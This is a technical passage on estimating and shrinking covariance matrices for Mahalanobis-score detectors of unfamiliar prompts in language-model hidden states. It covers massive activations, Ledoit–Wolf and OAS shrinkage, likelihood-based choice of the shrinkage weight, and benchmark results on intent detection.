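If a detector scores whole prompts, it is safest to fit the covariance on one vector per prompt, computed the same way as the vectors it will score. Averaging removes most of the token-specific variance, so a covariance fitted on individual tokens would be wrong for averaged vectors even with unlimited data. If the detector scores tokens, the dimension d divided by the number of prompts is a more cautious guide to the noise in the estimate than d divided by the number of tokens.

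### How the variance is spread

The variance of hidden states is very uneven across directions. Li and colleagues measured it in OLMo-2 and Pythia, two families of open models, using the last token of each of 15,000 passages of web text. They found that the eigenvalues of the covariance follow a power law in which the i-th largest is roughly proportional to 1/i^α, so a larger α means faster decay.

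A common summary of such a spectrum is the effective rank. If pᵢ is the share of the total variance that lies along the i-th eigenvector, the effective rank is

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the covariance eigenvalues, normalized to sum to 1. It equals d when all directions have the same variance and 1 when a single direction has all of it. For eigenvalues that follow a power law with α = 1 and d = 4096, it is about 430.

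Effective ranks from different papers are often not comparable. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) uses singular values in the formula instead of eigenvalues. If the data are centred, singular values are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, so this would raise the effective rank in the example from 430 to about 3,140. Janiak and colleagues define effective rank as the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue, which would give 8.9. Another common measure, the number of directions that hold 90% of the variance, would give about 1,680.

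*Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) looks at how many directions hold 80% of the variance in feed-forward activations, the intermediate values inside each layer. It describes a sharp change when α, the exponent of the power law for the variances, is near 1.2: below this value at least half the directions are needed, and above it fewer than 10%. Summing the power law directly for 4,096 dimensions gives a more gradual change, with the share of directions needed falling from 50% at α = 0.7 to 17% at α = 1 and 3% at α = 1.2.

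A low effective rank does not reduce the number of prompts that an ordinary inverse needs. It is also not enough reason to keep only the top directions, because the lower-variance directions can contain much more than noise. Li and colleagues tested this with OLMo-2-7B on SciQ, a set of four-option science questions. The model answered 97.0% correctly, and its accuracy was the same after they removed the 50 highest-variance directions. When they kept only those 50, accuracy fell to 30.8%, close to guessing. Detecting unfamiliar prompts is a different task from answering questions, so the effect on detection could differ.

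Training also changes the spectrum. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on example answers or on human preferences tends to spread the variance over more directions, while reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers concentrates it. A covariance matrix estimated from a base model may therefore describe its chat version poorly, so the builder should refit the detector after any fine-tuning.

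A small sample makes the spectrum look more concentrated than it is. With 200 prompts, the effective rank cannot exceed 199, whatever its true value. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) reports a related problem with the covariance of gradients, which measure how a model's output responds to changes in its hidden states. On three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, about 100 directions held 95% of the sample variance. But the sample had only 200 text prefixes, and the leading 128 directions did not match between two halves of the data, so the paper does not present these figures as properties of the models. A builder can run the same check by splitting the prompts in two and comparing the leading eigenvectors.

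The effective rank can also describe the dependence between tokens. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) applies it to the covariance between token positions instead of between dimensions. A low value means a few shared patterns account for most of the variation across tokens. The value falls to a minimum at some depth and then rises, so the number of effectively independent tokens in a prompt depends on the layer.

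### Massive activations

A few coordinates can dominate the covariance. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes coordinates hundreds or thousands of times larger than typical ones, concentrated at a single token position and nearly the same for every input. These massive activations differ from outlier dimensions, which stay unusual across many tokens, as *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) also notes.

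Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, looked for massive activations in 24 recent open models using 5,000 texts. They counted an activation as massive if it exceeded 100 and was more than 1,000 times the median size within the same token's hidden state. They reported that 20 of the 24 models had at least one. But the values they list for two of those 20, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3.5-27B, are only about 59 and 742 times the median, so the correct count may be nearer 18.

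| Model | Largest activation listed | Median size in the same token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 3.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17,664 | 3.14 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.94 |
| Gemma 3 27B (instruction-tuned) | 696,320 | 31.2 |

The range is very wide even among models of similar size, so the builder has to measure it for the model in use. In 22 of the 24 models, the largest activation was in the hidden states rather than in another component.

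The effect of this on the covariance depends on which tokens are used. Suppose a builder pools every token of many 100-token prompts on Qwen3-8B, and one token in each prompt has a value of 17,664 in a particular coordinate, where the other tokens are near zero. That coordinate then has a variance of about 3.1 million. If each of the other 4,095 coordinates had a variance of 20, it would account for 97% of the total variance.

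*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that one or two principal components accounted for 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of models with very large activations there, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B and GPT-2. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, whose measured activations reached only 30 to 40, needed hundreds of components at every depth.

When hidden states are averaged over a prompt's tokens, a coordinate with a massive activation mostly reflects the prompt's length. A value of 17,664 at one token contributes 353 to the average of a 50-token prompt and 88 to that of a 200-token prompt. Leaving the affected token out of the average avoids this. Using that token alone would be worse than averaging. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found in Qwen3-4B that, once the massive activation appears, the token's hidden state keeps almost the same direction for different inputs, so it carries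 little information about the prompt. The last token is usually a safer choice, because massive activations tend to occur near the start of the text.

In exact arithmetic, an ordinary inverse of the covariance would cancel a coordinate's unusually large scale. Other estimators are more sensitive to it. For example, such a coordinate would inflate the average variance, so a shrinkage target based on that average would be far too large for every direction with typical variance.

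Rounding can cause problems even with an ordinary inverse. Models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values just below 8,000 are 32 apart. The five largest activations that Chen and colleagues list for Qwen2.5-1.5B are all 7,968. If a coordinate rounds to the same value for every fitting prompt, its variance is zero and the sample covariance has no inverse, however many prompts there are. With the 0.000001 that pytorch-ood adds to the diagonal, a new prompt that rounds to the next value up would have its score increased by about a billion. Converting the stored numbers to double precision does not restore the lost digits, so the builder should find and remove constant coordinates.

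### Dividing each vector by its length

If the Euclidean length of the hidden states varies a lot from prompt to prompt, the Mahalanobis score partly measures that length. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested a remedy on image classifiers. They divided every feature vector by its length before computing the means and the covariance, and did the same to the feature vector of each new input.

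High-dimensional Gaussian vectors should all have nearly the same length. The feature vectors of SwinV2-B, one of the classifiers on which Mahalanobis detection had worked badly, varied much more in length than this, both between and within classes. Images with short vectors got low Mahalanobis scores whether or not they were in-distribution, so the detector missed many OOD images. Dividing each vector by its length weakened the link between length and score. It also made the class variances more similar, which suits a tied covariance.

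Müller and Hein's FPR is the share of OOD images that the detector misses when it accepts 95% of ID images. On NINCO, a set of OOD images checked to exclude familiar classes, normalization reduced the FPR from 58.2% to 31.3% for SwinV2-B. Across 44 models and five OOD datasets, the average FPR fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Excluding one model that went from 95.5% to 44.5%, the average reduction was still 6.6 points. Three models got worse, by 2.5 to 2.9 points. Two of them came from a training recipe that already produced vectors of fairly constant length.

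Janiak and colleagues make the strength of the scaling adjustable. They replace each vector z with

z / ‖z‖^β,

which keeps its direction and changes its length from ‖z‖ to ‖z‖^(1−β). A β of 0 leaves the vector alone, and a β of 1 gives every vector length 1. At 0.5, lengths of 50 and 100 become about 7.1 and 10, so the longer vector is 1.4 times the length of the shorter one instead of twice.

They choose β using only ID data. For each value on a grid from −2 to 2, they compute two quantities. The first is the local intrinsic dimensionality, which is the number of directions the data occupy around a typical point, estimated from the distances to the 50 nearest neighbours. The second is how steeply the logarithms of the tied covariance's eigenvalues fall. They multiply the two, plot the product against β and pick the β at the most pronounced turning point inside the grid.

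Over 12 image models, the average FPR was 37.2% without scaling, 36.0% with full normalization and 35.3% with the chosen β. The main benefit of choosing β was to avoid raising the FPR. On one large vision transformer, full normalization raised it from 25.3% to 28.2%, while the chosen β kept it at 25.3%. However, on one version of the model EVA02, the chosen β gave a higher FPR than full normalization, 39.5% compared with 38.2%.

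Neither paper tested language models, and there are reasons to expect different results there. A massive activation can account for almost all of a vector's length, so dividing by that length would shrink every other coordinate to nearly zero. Hidden states also tend to point in similar directions (anisotropy), so their mean lies far from the origin. Both methods measure length from the origin, but variation in distance from the mean is what distorts a Mahalanobis score, and dividing by length may remove only part of that variation. Hidden states taken after the model's final normalization layer have already lost most of their variation in length.

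Full normalization is still easy enough to try, since it has no settings and needs no extra data. Choosing β by the rule of Janiak and colleagues is harder with few prompts. They had the ImageNet training set, which contains over a million images. With a thousand prompts in 4,096 dimensions, most of the sample eigenvalues are zero, so the slope of their logarithms is undefined.

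## Shrinking the sample covariance

Shrinkage evens out the weights by mixing the sample covariance S with a much simpler matrix, the target. The usual target gives every direction the same variance v = tr(S)/d, the average of the d variances on the diagonal of S. The estimate is

(1 − α)S + αvI,

where I is the identity matrix and the weight α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0 this is the sample covariance. At α = 1 the Mahalanobis score ranks prompts exactly as Euclidean distance does.

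### What shrinkage does to the eigenvalues

Adding a multiple of the identity doesn't change the eigenvectors, so shrinkage changes only the eigenvalues. Each λᵢ becomes (1 − α)λᵢ + αv, which moves it a fraction α of the way towards the average, v. In the earlier example with 10,000 prompts and equal true variances, an α of 0.3 narrows the range of the eigenvalues from 0.13–2.69 to 0.39–2.18, so the largest weight is 5.6 times the smallest instead of 21 times. For the shift with Δ = 128, AUROC rises from 0.78 to 0.82, compared with 0.84 when Σ is known.

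When there are fewer prompts than dimensions, the fitting prompts do not vary in some directions. Shrinkage gives these directions a variance of αv instead of zero. This keeps the score from ignoring them, as it does with the pseudo-inverse, or depending on them almost entirely, as it can when the software adds only a tiny constant.

Shrinkage underweights directions whose true variance is low. If the average variance is 1 and one direction has a true variance of 0.01, an α of 0.1 raises the estimate to 0.109 and cuts the direction's weight from 100 to about 9. Much of the evidence that a prompt is unfamiliar can lie in such directions, so too much shrinkage also reduces accuracy.

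Many programs add a ridge instead, which means adding a constant τ to every diagonal entry of S. The two methods are equivalent, because

(1 − α)S + αvI = (1 − α)(S + τI), with τ = αv/(1 − α).

The factor 1 − α rescales every score equally, so it leaves AUROC unchanged. An α of 0.3 with an average variance of 1 corresponds to a ridge of 0.43. The same α has the same relative effect whatever the scale of the hidden states, whereas a ridge of 0.43 would do almost nothing at a layer with an average variance of 1,000. The 0.000001 that pytorch-ood adds to the undivided sum is also a ridge. With a thousand prompts and an average variance of 1, it is equivalent to an α of about one billionth.

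### Balancing bias against noise

The best-known rule for choosing α comes from *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices* (Ledoit and Wolf, 2004). Ledoit and Wolf look for the α that, on average, minimizes ‖·‖², the sum of the squared entries of the difference between the estimate and the true Σ.

Treat v as known for the moment. The error of the estimate has two parts,

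α(vI − Σ) + (1 − α)(S − Σ).

The left part is a bias, the same for every sample of prompts, and the right part is sampling noise that averages to zero. The cross term between them therefore vanishes, and the expected squared error is

α²A + (1 − α)²B,

where A = ‖Σ − vI‖² measures how wrong the target is and B is the expected value of ‖S − Σ‖², the noise in the sample covariance. Setting the derivative to zero gives

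α = B/(A + B).

At the best α, the squared error is (1 − α)B, where B is the squared error without shrinkage. Shrinkage therefore reduces the squared error by a fraction α, which is only 5% if the best α is 0.05.

Both A and B depend on the unknown Σ, but the prompts contain enough information to estimate them. The sum A + B is the expected value of ‖S − vI‖², which the builder can compute directly. To estimate B, Ledoit and Wolf use the fact that S is the average of n matrices xₖxₖᵀ, where xₖ is the deviation of prompt k from the mean. The more these matrices differ from one another, the noisier their average. In the form that Chen, Wiesel and colleagues (2009), in *Shrinkage Algorithms for MMSE Covariance Estimation*, give, the weight is

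α = min(1, Σₖ‖xₖxₖᵀ − S‖² / (n²[tr(S²) − tr(S)²/d])).

If S = (1/n) Σₖ xₖxₖᵀ, the numerator simplifies to Σₖ‖xₖ‖⁴ − n·tr(S²), so the program doesn't need to build a separate matrix for each prompt.

The rule assumes independent prompts, a ratio d/n that stays bounded as d and n grow, and eighth moments that are bounded on average. It also requires correlations between products of variables to meet a condition that elliptical distributions satisfy, but the data need not be Gaussian. Under these assumptions, no other weighted combination of S and I has a smaller expected squared error in the limit. In Ledoit and Wolf's simulations, the limiting result was already a good approximation with 20 observations and 20 variables.

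### Gaussian and heavy-tailed hidden states

Chen and colleagues aimed to improve on Ledoit–Wolf when n is very small. With a single observation x and a known mean, the only matrix xxᵀ equals S, so the Ledoit–Wolf numerator is zero. The formula then puts no weight on the target, even though the sample covariance is least reliable when n = 1.

Their alternative, oracle approximating shrinkage (OAS), assumes Gaussian data, for which the best weight is an explicit function of Σ. They insert a first guess for Σ into that function, use the resulting weight to improve the guess, and repeat. The process converges to

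α = min(1, [(1 − 2/d)tr(S²) + tr(S)²] / [(n + 1 − 2/d)(tr(S²) − tr(S)²/d)]).

With one observation, this gives α = 1. In the paper's simulations, OAS had a smaller squared error than the Ledoit–Wolf weight on small samples.

The Gaussian assumption behind OAS can lead to large errors when the data have heavy tails. Lewis (2026), in *Extending the Oracle Approximating Shrinkage to General Distributions*, compared the two weights in 120 dimensions with 30 observations. On Gaussian data, both had an error of 0.59 times the size of the true covariance. On data from a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, the Ledoit–Wolf error was 0.63 and the OAS error was 1.19, higher than the error of 1 that an estimate of all zeros would have.

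The two formulas differ in how they treat the lengths of the vectors. A few very long deviations make S noisier, and the Ledoit–Wolf numerator picks this up through the fourth powers of the lengths. OAS uses only the traces of S and S², which do not show how much the lengths vary. Lewis corrects this by adding

(1 − 1/d)[variance of ‖x‖² − 2tr(S²)]

to the OAS numerator. The bracket is the amount by which the squared lengths vary more than they would for Gaussian data, and with this correction OAS comes close to Ledoit–Wolf again.

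When the lengths of the hidden states vary by about 10% and the variances are equal, the correction raises the weight by about 4%, so either formula would do. When the lengths vary more, the Ledoit–Wolf weight is the safer default, since it performs almost as well as the alternative on Gaussian data.

### Why the most accurate covariance is not the best for detection

The Mahalanobis score uses the inverse of the covariance, and a small squared error in a matrix does not guarantee a small error in its inverse. The two errors differ most when the variances are very unequal, as they are in hidden states.

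Suppose the i-th largest variance is 1/i, a power law of the kind that Li and colleagues measured, and the builder has 5,000 Gaussian prompts in 4,096 dimensions. The largest variance is 1 and the median is about 0.0005. An error of 0.01 in either variance adds the same amount to the squared error, but it changes the largest direction's weight in the Mahalanobis score by 1% and can change the median direction's weight by a factor of about 20. The squared error depends mostly on the few large variances, which the sample covariance estimates well from 5,000 prompts, so the Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage weight is only about 0.01.

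We can calculate what this does to detection by extending the factor √(1 − γ) to a covariance with a ridge τ. For true variances λᵢ, find the number κ that solves

κ(1 − D₁/n) = τ, where D₁ = Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ),

and let D₂ = Σᵢ λᵢ²/(λᵢ + κ)². If the shift of the OOD prompts is spread evenly over all directions after whitening, the signal-to-noise ratio is multiplied by

D₁√(1 − D₂/n) / √(d·D₂).

With no ridge and n above d, κ is zero, both sums equal d and the factor is √(1 − γ) again. For a shift with Δ = 128, the results are:

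| α | How the builder might arrive at it | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No shrinkage | 0.66 |
| 0.01 | Smallest squared error (Ledoit–Wolf) | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | Fixed in advance | 0.79 |
| 0.17 | Highest Gaussian likelihood on new ID prompts | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | Fixed in advance | 0.77 |
| – | Σ known | 0.84 |

The Ledoit–Wolf weight reduces the covariance estimate's squared error by only 1%, but it recovers more than a third of the lost AUROC. A weight ten times larger recovers about 70% of the loss. Weights from 0.1 to 0.3 all give an AUROC of about 0.79.

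With 1,000 prompts and the same variances, every α from just above zero to about 0.35 gives an AUROC of 0.73 or 0.74. A builder who always uses the Ledoit–Wolf weight would therefore gain nothing by increasing the number of prompts from 1,000 to 5,000. The weight is too small to remove the harm caused by a sample size close to d.

These figures assume a shift that is equally visible in every whitened direction. If OOD prompts differ mainly in high-variance directions, a larger α is better because it moves the score towards Euclidean distance. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) discusses this case for a fine-tuned text classifier and notes limits to how much shrinkage can help.

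### Choosing α with held-out ID prompts

A builder can choose α for the data at hand without any OOD examples, by setting aside some ID prompts and checking how well each candidate covariance predicts them. For a Gaussian model, this means choosing the α that minimises

log det Σ_α + (average squared Mahalanobis score of the held-out prompts),

where Σ_α is the shrunk covariance fitted to the other prompts. If α is too small, the held-out prompts get very high scores because of the noisy directions. If it is too large, the determinant grows, because the model spreads its probability over a larger region than the prompts occupy.

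This criterion penalizes relative errors, so doubling a variance carries the same penalty whether the variance is large or small. That suits a score that divides by variances. This is why the likelihood gives an α of 0.17 in the power-law example, which is almost the best value for detection there.

The search takes little compute because shrinkage does not change the eigenvectors. The program decomposes S once and expresses each held-out prompt in terms of the eigenvectors of S. For each new α, it only recomputes the d divisors and their logarithms. The grid of α values should be logarithmic, for example from one millionth to 1.

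With few prompts, the builder may not want to set any aside. Leave-one-out validation fits the covariance n times, each time without one prompt, and scores that prompt. Theiler (2012), in *The incredible shrinking covariance estimator*, explains a shortcut by Hoffbeck and Landgrebe that needs only one inverse for each α. Let β = (1 − α)/(n − 1), and let r be the score of a prompt under nβS + α times the target, which still includes that prompt. When the mean is known, the score without it is

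r/(1 − βr).

The logarithm of the determinant changes by log(1 − βr). Theiler's appendix adjusts the coefficients to account for estimating the mean. For a thousand prompts, the shortcut replaces a thousand matrix inversions with one.

Theiler tested the method on Gaussian data simulated from the covariance of an aerial image with 224 colour channels. The best α was between 0.0001 and 0.0005 with 45 samples and only a few millionths with 5,600. A fixed α of 0.1 would be hundreds of times too large for data like these, even with only 45 samples. In the power-law example, the best α was about 0.2. No single value suits every spectrum, so running the search on each layer is worthwhile.

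Cross-validation is subject to sampling noise, and with very few prompts a formula can choose a better α. In scikit-learn's *Shrinkage covariance estimation*, an example with 20 samples in 40 dimensions, both Ledoit–Wolf and OAS predicted new data better than a cross-validated α did. Cross-validation is more useful when the builder starts from something other than the sample covariance or shrinks toward a different target. *Linear Shrinkage Estimation of Covariance Matrices Using Low-Complexity Cross-Validation* (2018) notes that the existing formulas all assume a sample covariance and that extending OAS to other targets is not trivial.

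Near-duplicate prompts, like tokens from the same prompt, need to stay on the same side of the split, or the search will choose an α that is too small for new prompts.

### One outlier dimension

A massive activation inflates the average variance, and therefore the shrinkage target. If 4,095 dimensions have a variance of 1 and one has a variance of 100,000, the average is about 25.4, so an α of 0.1 adds about 2.5 to the variance of each ordinary dimension.

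If the ordinary variances are equal, this does no harm and removes most of the sampling noise. But if one of them is 0.01 while the others are 1, its estimate becomes 2.55 and theirs become 3.44. That direction should get 100 times the weight of each of the others, but it gets only 1.35 times. The detector in effect uses Euclidean distance in every dimension except the outlier.

The Ledoit–Wolf weight fails in the opposite way. The outlier dominates the squared error, so the target appears to fit very badly and the formula gives a tiny α. For Gaussian data with 5,000 prompts, α is about 0.0004, which adds only 0.01 to each ordinary variance. When the ordinary variances are all equal, AUROC for the shift with Δ = 128 rises only from 0.66 to 0.69.

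Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation over the fitting prompts before shrinking fixes this, because every dimension then has a variance of 1, as does the target. In this example, the Ledoit–Wolf weight would be close to 1, and AUROC would be close to the 0.84 achieved with a known Σ. Standardizing doesn't change scores computed with the ordinary inverse, but it matters for any method that shrinks towards equal variances.

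Shrinking the covariance of the standardized data towards the identity is the same as shrinking the original covariance towards its own diagonal. Theiler also tested the diagonal target. With 45 samples, the best α rose from at most 0.0005 to between 0.004 and 0.008, as expected for a target that fits the data better.

Recent detectors combine standardization with shrinkage. *CLASP* (2026), which works with vision-language models, standardizes each coordinate, applies Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage and then adds a small ridge for numerical stability. It also adds a small constant to each standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero when a coordinate is the same for every fitting prompt. *Decodable but Not Detectable* applies Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage to 77 standardized features per text.

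Standardizing each coordinate fixes a high-variance direction only if it lies along a single coordinate, as massive activations do. A direction that mixes many coordinates can still have high variance afterwards, which would show up in a plot of the eigenvalues of the standardized data's covariance.

### Shrinking each eigenvalue separately

Linear shrinkage moves every eigenvalue the same fraction of the way toward their average. Ledoit and Wolf (2012), in *Nonlinear shrinkage estimation of large-dimensional covariance matrices*, point out that this is only a first approximation. It works well when d/n is large or the true variances are similar, but "hardly improves at all" on the sample covariance when d/n is small or the variances are widely spread. Hidden states have widely spread variances, so correcting each eigenvalue separately is an attractive alternative.

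The method keeps the sample eigenvectors uᵢ and looks for the best variance to assign to each. For squared error, the best variance is uᵢᵀΣuᵢ, the true variance along uᵢ. These values are less spread out than the true eigenvalues because each sample eigenvector mixes several true ones.

Computing uᵢᵀΣuᵢ seems to require the unknown Σ, but random matrix theory gives an approximation based on the sample eigenvalues alone. Ledoit and Wolf (2017), in *Analytical Nonlinear Shrinkage of Large-Dimensional Covariance Matrices*, replace each sample eigenvalue λ with

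λ / ([πγλf(λ)]² + [1 − γ − πγλH(λ)]²),

for γ below 1. Here f is a smoothed density of the sample eigenvalues and H is its Hilbert transform, which is large and positive when many eigenvalues lie just above λ and large and negative when many lie just below. The formula therefore pulls each eigenvalue towards its neighbours instead of towards one overall average. With equal true variances, it turns every eigenvalue between 0.13 and 2.69 back into 1.

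The 2012 version required n to be larger than d and relied on a slow numerical search. The 2017 formula is typically 1,000 times faster and takes fewer than thirty lines of code. It can handle 10,000 dimensions, and it also works when n is below d.

The formula's assumptions are stricter than those of linear shrinkage. The true variances must stay between fixed positive bounds, and the data must be a linear mixture of independent variables with finite sixteenth moments, though simulations suggest that fourth moments are enough. A massive activation makes the bound on the variances less plausible, and hidden states whose overall length varies are not such a mixture. The formula is probably safest on already standardized vectors with fairly constant lengths.

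Nonlinear shrinkage also does not fully settle which error to minimise. In 2012 Ledoit and Wolf called it "ad hoc" to estimate the inverse covariance by inverting a covariance estimate, and got markedly better results by shrinking the inverse eigenvalues directly. Their 2021 paper, *Shrinkage estimation of large covariance matrices*, lists the best replacement for an eigenvalue under different measures of error. For squared error in the inverse, it is 1/(uᵢᵀΣ⁻¹uᵢ).

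The two answers can differ a lot. In the earlier example, the true variances are 1.9 and 0.1. If a sample eigenvector lies halfway between those two directions, the best variance for it is 1.0 by squared error in the covariance and 0.19 by squared error in the inverse, so its weight is about five times as high under the second measure.

The best replacement for each eigenvalue under the Gaussian likelihood is also uᵢᵀΣuᵢ, the same as when minimizing error in the covariance. The likelihood and Ledoit–Wolf weights therefore differ in the power-law example because a single α is used for all the eigenvalues. The best single α depends strongly on which eigenvalues count most, but this doesn't matter when each eigenvalue has its own correction.

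Other researchers have focused on estimating the inverse covariance or the distance itself. Bodnar, Gupta and Parolya (2013), in *Optimal Linear Shrinkage Estimator for Large Dimensional Precision Matrix*, apply linear shrinkage directly to the precision matrix and minimise its squared error. Gavish and colleagues treat the ordinary Mahalanobis distance as one possible rule for transforming the eigenvalues and derive a better rule for data with added measurement noise. None of these methods optimises AUROC directly. For a first detector, linear shrinkage of the covariance with α chosen by likelihood is simpler, and in the power-law example a better method could raise AUROC by only about 0.05.

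### Computing the inverse

A covariance matrix for 4,096 dimensions takes 134 MB in double precision, and one for 8,192 dimensions takes 537 MB. One matrix fits easily in memory, but a detector that keeps one for each of 32 layers needs 4.3 GB at d = 4096 and 17 GB at d = 8192. Single precision halves these figures.

When n is smaller than d, the program never has to build the large matrix. Stack the n fitting deviations as the rows of a matrix X, so that S = XᵀX/(n − 1). The Sherman–Morrison–Woodbury formula then gives

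(S + τI)⁻¹ = (1/τ)[I − Xᵀ(XXᵀ + (n − 1)τI)⁻¹X],

and the only matrix left to invert has n rows and n columns. If g = X(x − μ) holds the inner products of the new deviation with each fitting deviation, the score is

(1/τ)[‖x − μ‖² − gᵀ(XXᵀ + (n − 1)τI)⁻¹g].

Dividing by 1 − α gives the score for the shrunk covariance. The formula takes the squared Euclidean distance and subtracts the part that the fitting prompts account for.

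With 1,000 prompts, the small matrix takes 8 MB and X takes 33 MB at d = 4096 or 66 MB at d = 8192. Scoring a prompt at d = 4096 takes about 5 million multiplications instead of 17 million. The program should do the subtraction in double precision because, when τ is small, the result is a small difference between two large numbers.

### Tests on intent detection

Talur and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on language models. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, which has 768-dimensional hidden states, to recognise intents from five or ten examples of each. They repeated every experiment 20 times, each time with a new random choice of examples.

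They first tested whether the covariance estimate caused the poor detection. On ROSTD, a set of requests to a virtual assistant, they fine-tuned the model on five examples per intent and then varied only the number of points used to estimate the covariance. AUROC was 85.0% with the 60 available points and 98.9% with 30,000, which a developer with so few examples would not have. The FPR, with OOD as the positive class, fell from 38% to 4%. The model's features were therefore good enough, and the poor detection came from the covariance estimate.

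Most of the improvement came within the first 400 points, well below the 768 dimensions. Talur and colleagues describe only a modest improvement after that and mention no drop near 768 points, where a pseudo-inverse detector should do worst on data with equal variances. Fine-tuned features probably vary mainly in a few directions, so the missing directions would matter less.

They then compared four estimates of the covariance using only the available examples: the sample covariance with a pseudo-inverse, shrinkage with α fixed at 0.1, shrinkage with the Ledoit–Wolf weight, and a diagonal covariance, which keeps the variances and drops the correlations. The table gives the mean AUROC in per cent. ROSTD-coarse is a version of ROSTD with three intents. For SNIPS, they treated two of the seven intents as OOD.

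| Dataset | Fitting points | Pseudo-inverse | α = 0.1 | Ledoit–Wolf | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD-coarse | 15 | 71.4 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 94.8 |
| SNIPS | 25 | 76.6 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 90.5 |
| ROSTD-coarse | 30 | 87.2 | 96.5 | 96.5 | 96.0 |
| SNIPS | 50 | 85.3 | 90.7 | 90.7 | 90.6 |
| ROSTD | 60 | 85.1 | 94.4 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| ROSTD | 120 | 94.4 | 97.4 | 97.3 | 96.8 |
| CLINC150 | 750 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 94.4 |
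| CLINC150 | 1,500 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.0 | 95.7 |

With 15 to 60 data points, using shrinkage instead of the pseudo-inverse raised AUROC by 5 to 24 points. The gain shrank as the number of data points grew, and it disappeared at 1,500 on CLINC150. When Talur and colleagues used only some of CLINC150's intents, with ten examples each, shrinkage again had a large advantage with few intents, but the advantage disappeared as they added more.

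The choice of replacement for the pseudo-inverse made little difference. Results with the fixed α and the Ledoit–Wolf weight never differed by more than 0.1 points, and the diagonal covariance was within 0.6 points of both. The standard deviation between repeats was often around 3 points on ROSTD and SNIPS, so the smallest differences there mean little. With a few dozen prompts, replacing the pseudo-inverse helps a great deal, whichever replacement is used.

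Shrinkage also did not make the Mahalanobis score much better than simpler methods. With five examples per intent, the energy score, which uses only the classifier's outputs and needs no covariance, reached 93.9% on ROSTD, 88.9% on SNIPS, 93.4% on ROSTD-coarse and 94.9% on CLINC150. The Mahalanobis score with shrinkage was 0.5 to 1.5 points higher on the first three datasets and slightly lower on CLINC150. It also still produced many false alarms. When set to catch 95% of OOD requests on ROSTD with 60 fitting points, the detector with α = 0.1 flagged 19% of familiar requests, compared with 36% for the pseudo-inverse.

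The CLINC150 result with 750 data points is harder to explain. The number of points nearly equals the number of dimensions, so the equal-variance formula predicts severe damage, yet the pseudo-inverse scored only half a point below shrinkage. The OOD requests may lie far enough from the known intents to be detected even with a noisy inverse.

A brief search found no similar comparison on hidden states with 2,000 or more dimensions. A fixed α of 0.1 and the Ledoit–Wolf weight may no longer perform equally well at that size, especially in models with massive activations. In those models, the two err in opposite directions unless the builder standardizes the hidden states first.

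## Keeping leading principal components and whitening them

Shrinkage keeps every direction and raises the smallest variances. Principal-component truncation drops the low-variance directions altogether, because their variances are the hardest to estimate. The procedure is short:

1. Subtract the mean of the fitting prompts from every hidden state.
2. Compute the eigenvectors uᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ of the sample covariance.
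3. Keep the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.
4. For a new prompt, find the component yᵢ of its deviation along each kept eigenvector and divide it by √λᵢ.
5. Add up the squares.

The result is

y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + … + y_k²/λ_k,

which is the Mahalanobis score restricted to k directions. With k = 64, the restricted covariance matrix has 2,080 distinct entries instead of the 8.4 million for 4,096 dimensions. The pseudo-inverse is the special case that keeps every direction with non-zero variance, so with a thousand prompts it usually has k = 999.

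Unlike the full Mahalanobis score, a score that keeps only the leading components depends on how the hidden state's coordinates are scaled. Multiplying one coordinate by 100 can bring it into the leading components and displace another direction. A model with massive activations therefore needs its coordinates standardized before this step too.

### Why full whitening changes nothing

With k = d, steps 1 to 4 are full whitening, so the result is the ordinary Mahalanobis score again. The same is true of any other whitening matrix W, because WᵀW = Σ⁻¹ and so

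‖W(x − μ)‖² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

*Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu, 2024) lists five common versions of whitening, including PCA, ZCA and Cholesky whitening. The versions differ only by a rotation or reflection of the whitened vectors, so each prompt's distance from the mean is the same under all five.

Whitening therefore has the same estimation problem as the Mahalanobis score. It can also hide the problem, because the fitting data have identity covariance after whitening even if the estimate is poor. Checking the whitening requires applying it to prompts not used in the fit.

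### A shift that truncation misses

Suppose the hidden state has ten uncorrelated dimensions, two with a variance of 38 and eight with a variance of 0.5. The first two hold 95% of the total variance of 80, so keeping 95% of the variance means keeping only those two dimensions.

Now suppose OOD prompts have the same covariance but lie 3 units away along one of the other eight dimensions. With the true covariance, the full score averages 10 for ID prompts, with a standard deviation of 4.5, and 28 for OOD prompts. The truncated score averages 2 for both, and its AUROC is exactly 0.5. Euclidean distance does little better, because the shift raises the average squared distance only from 80 to 89, and the standard deviation of squared distance among ID prompts is 76.

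Truncation helps if a shift of the same Mahalanobis size lies along one of the two leading dimensions. The shift still adds 18 to the score, but the standard deviation of scores among ID prompts falls from 4.5 to 2 because the eight uninformative dimensions no longer add noise. Whether to truncate depends on which dimensions separate OOD prompts from ID prompts, and the builder usually doesn't know that in advance.

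### Which directions carry the signal

Kamoi and Kobayashi make the best-known case for the low-variance directions. In their experiment, 503 of the 512 directions were almost useless for classification, but scores computed from those 503 alone detected house numbers as well as scores computed from all 512. This held even when they ignored the classes and fitted a single Gaussian, which gave an AUROC of 93.94% with the 503 directions and 93.92% with all 512.

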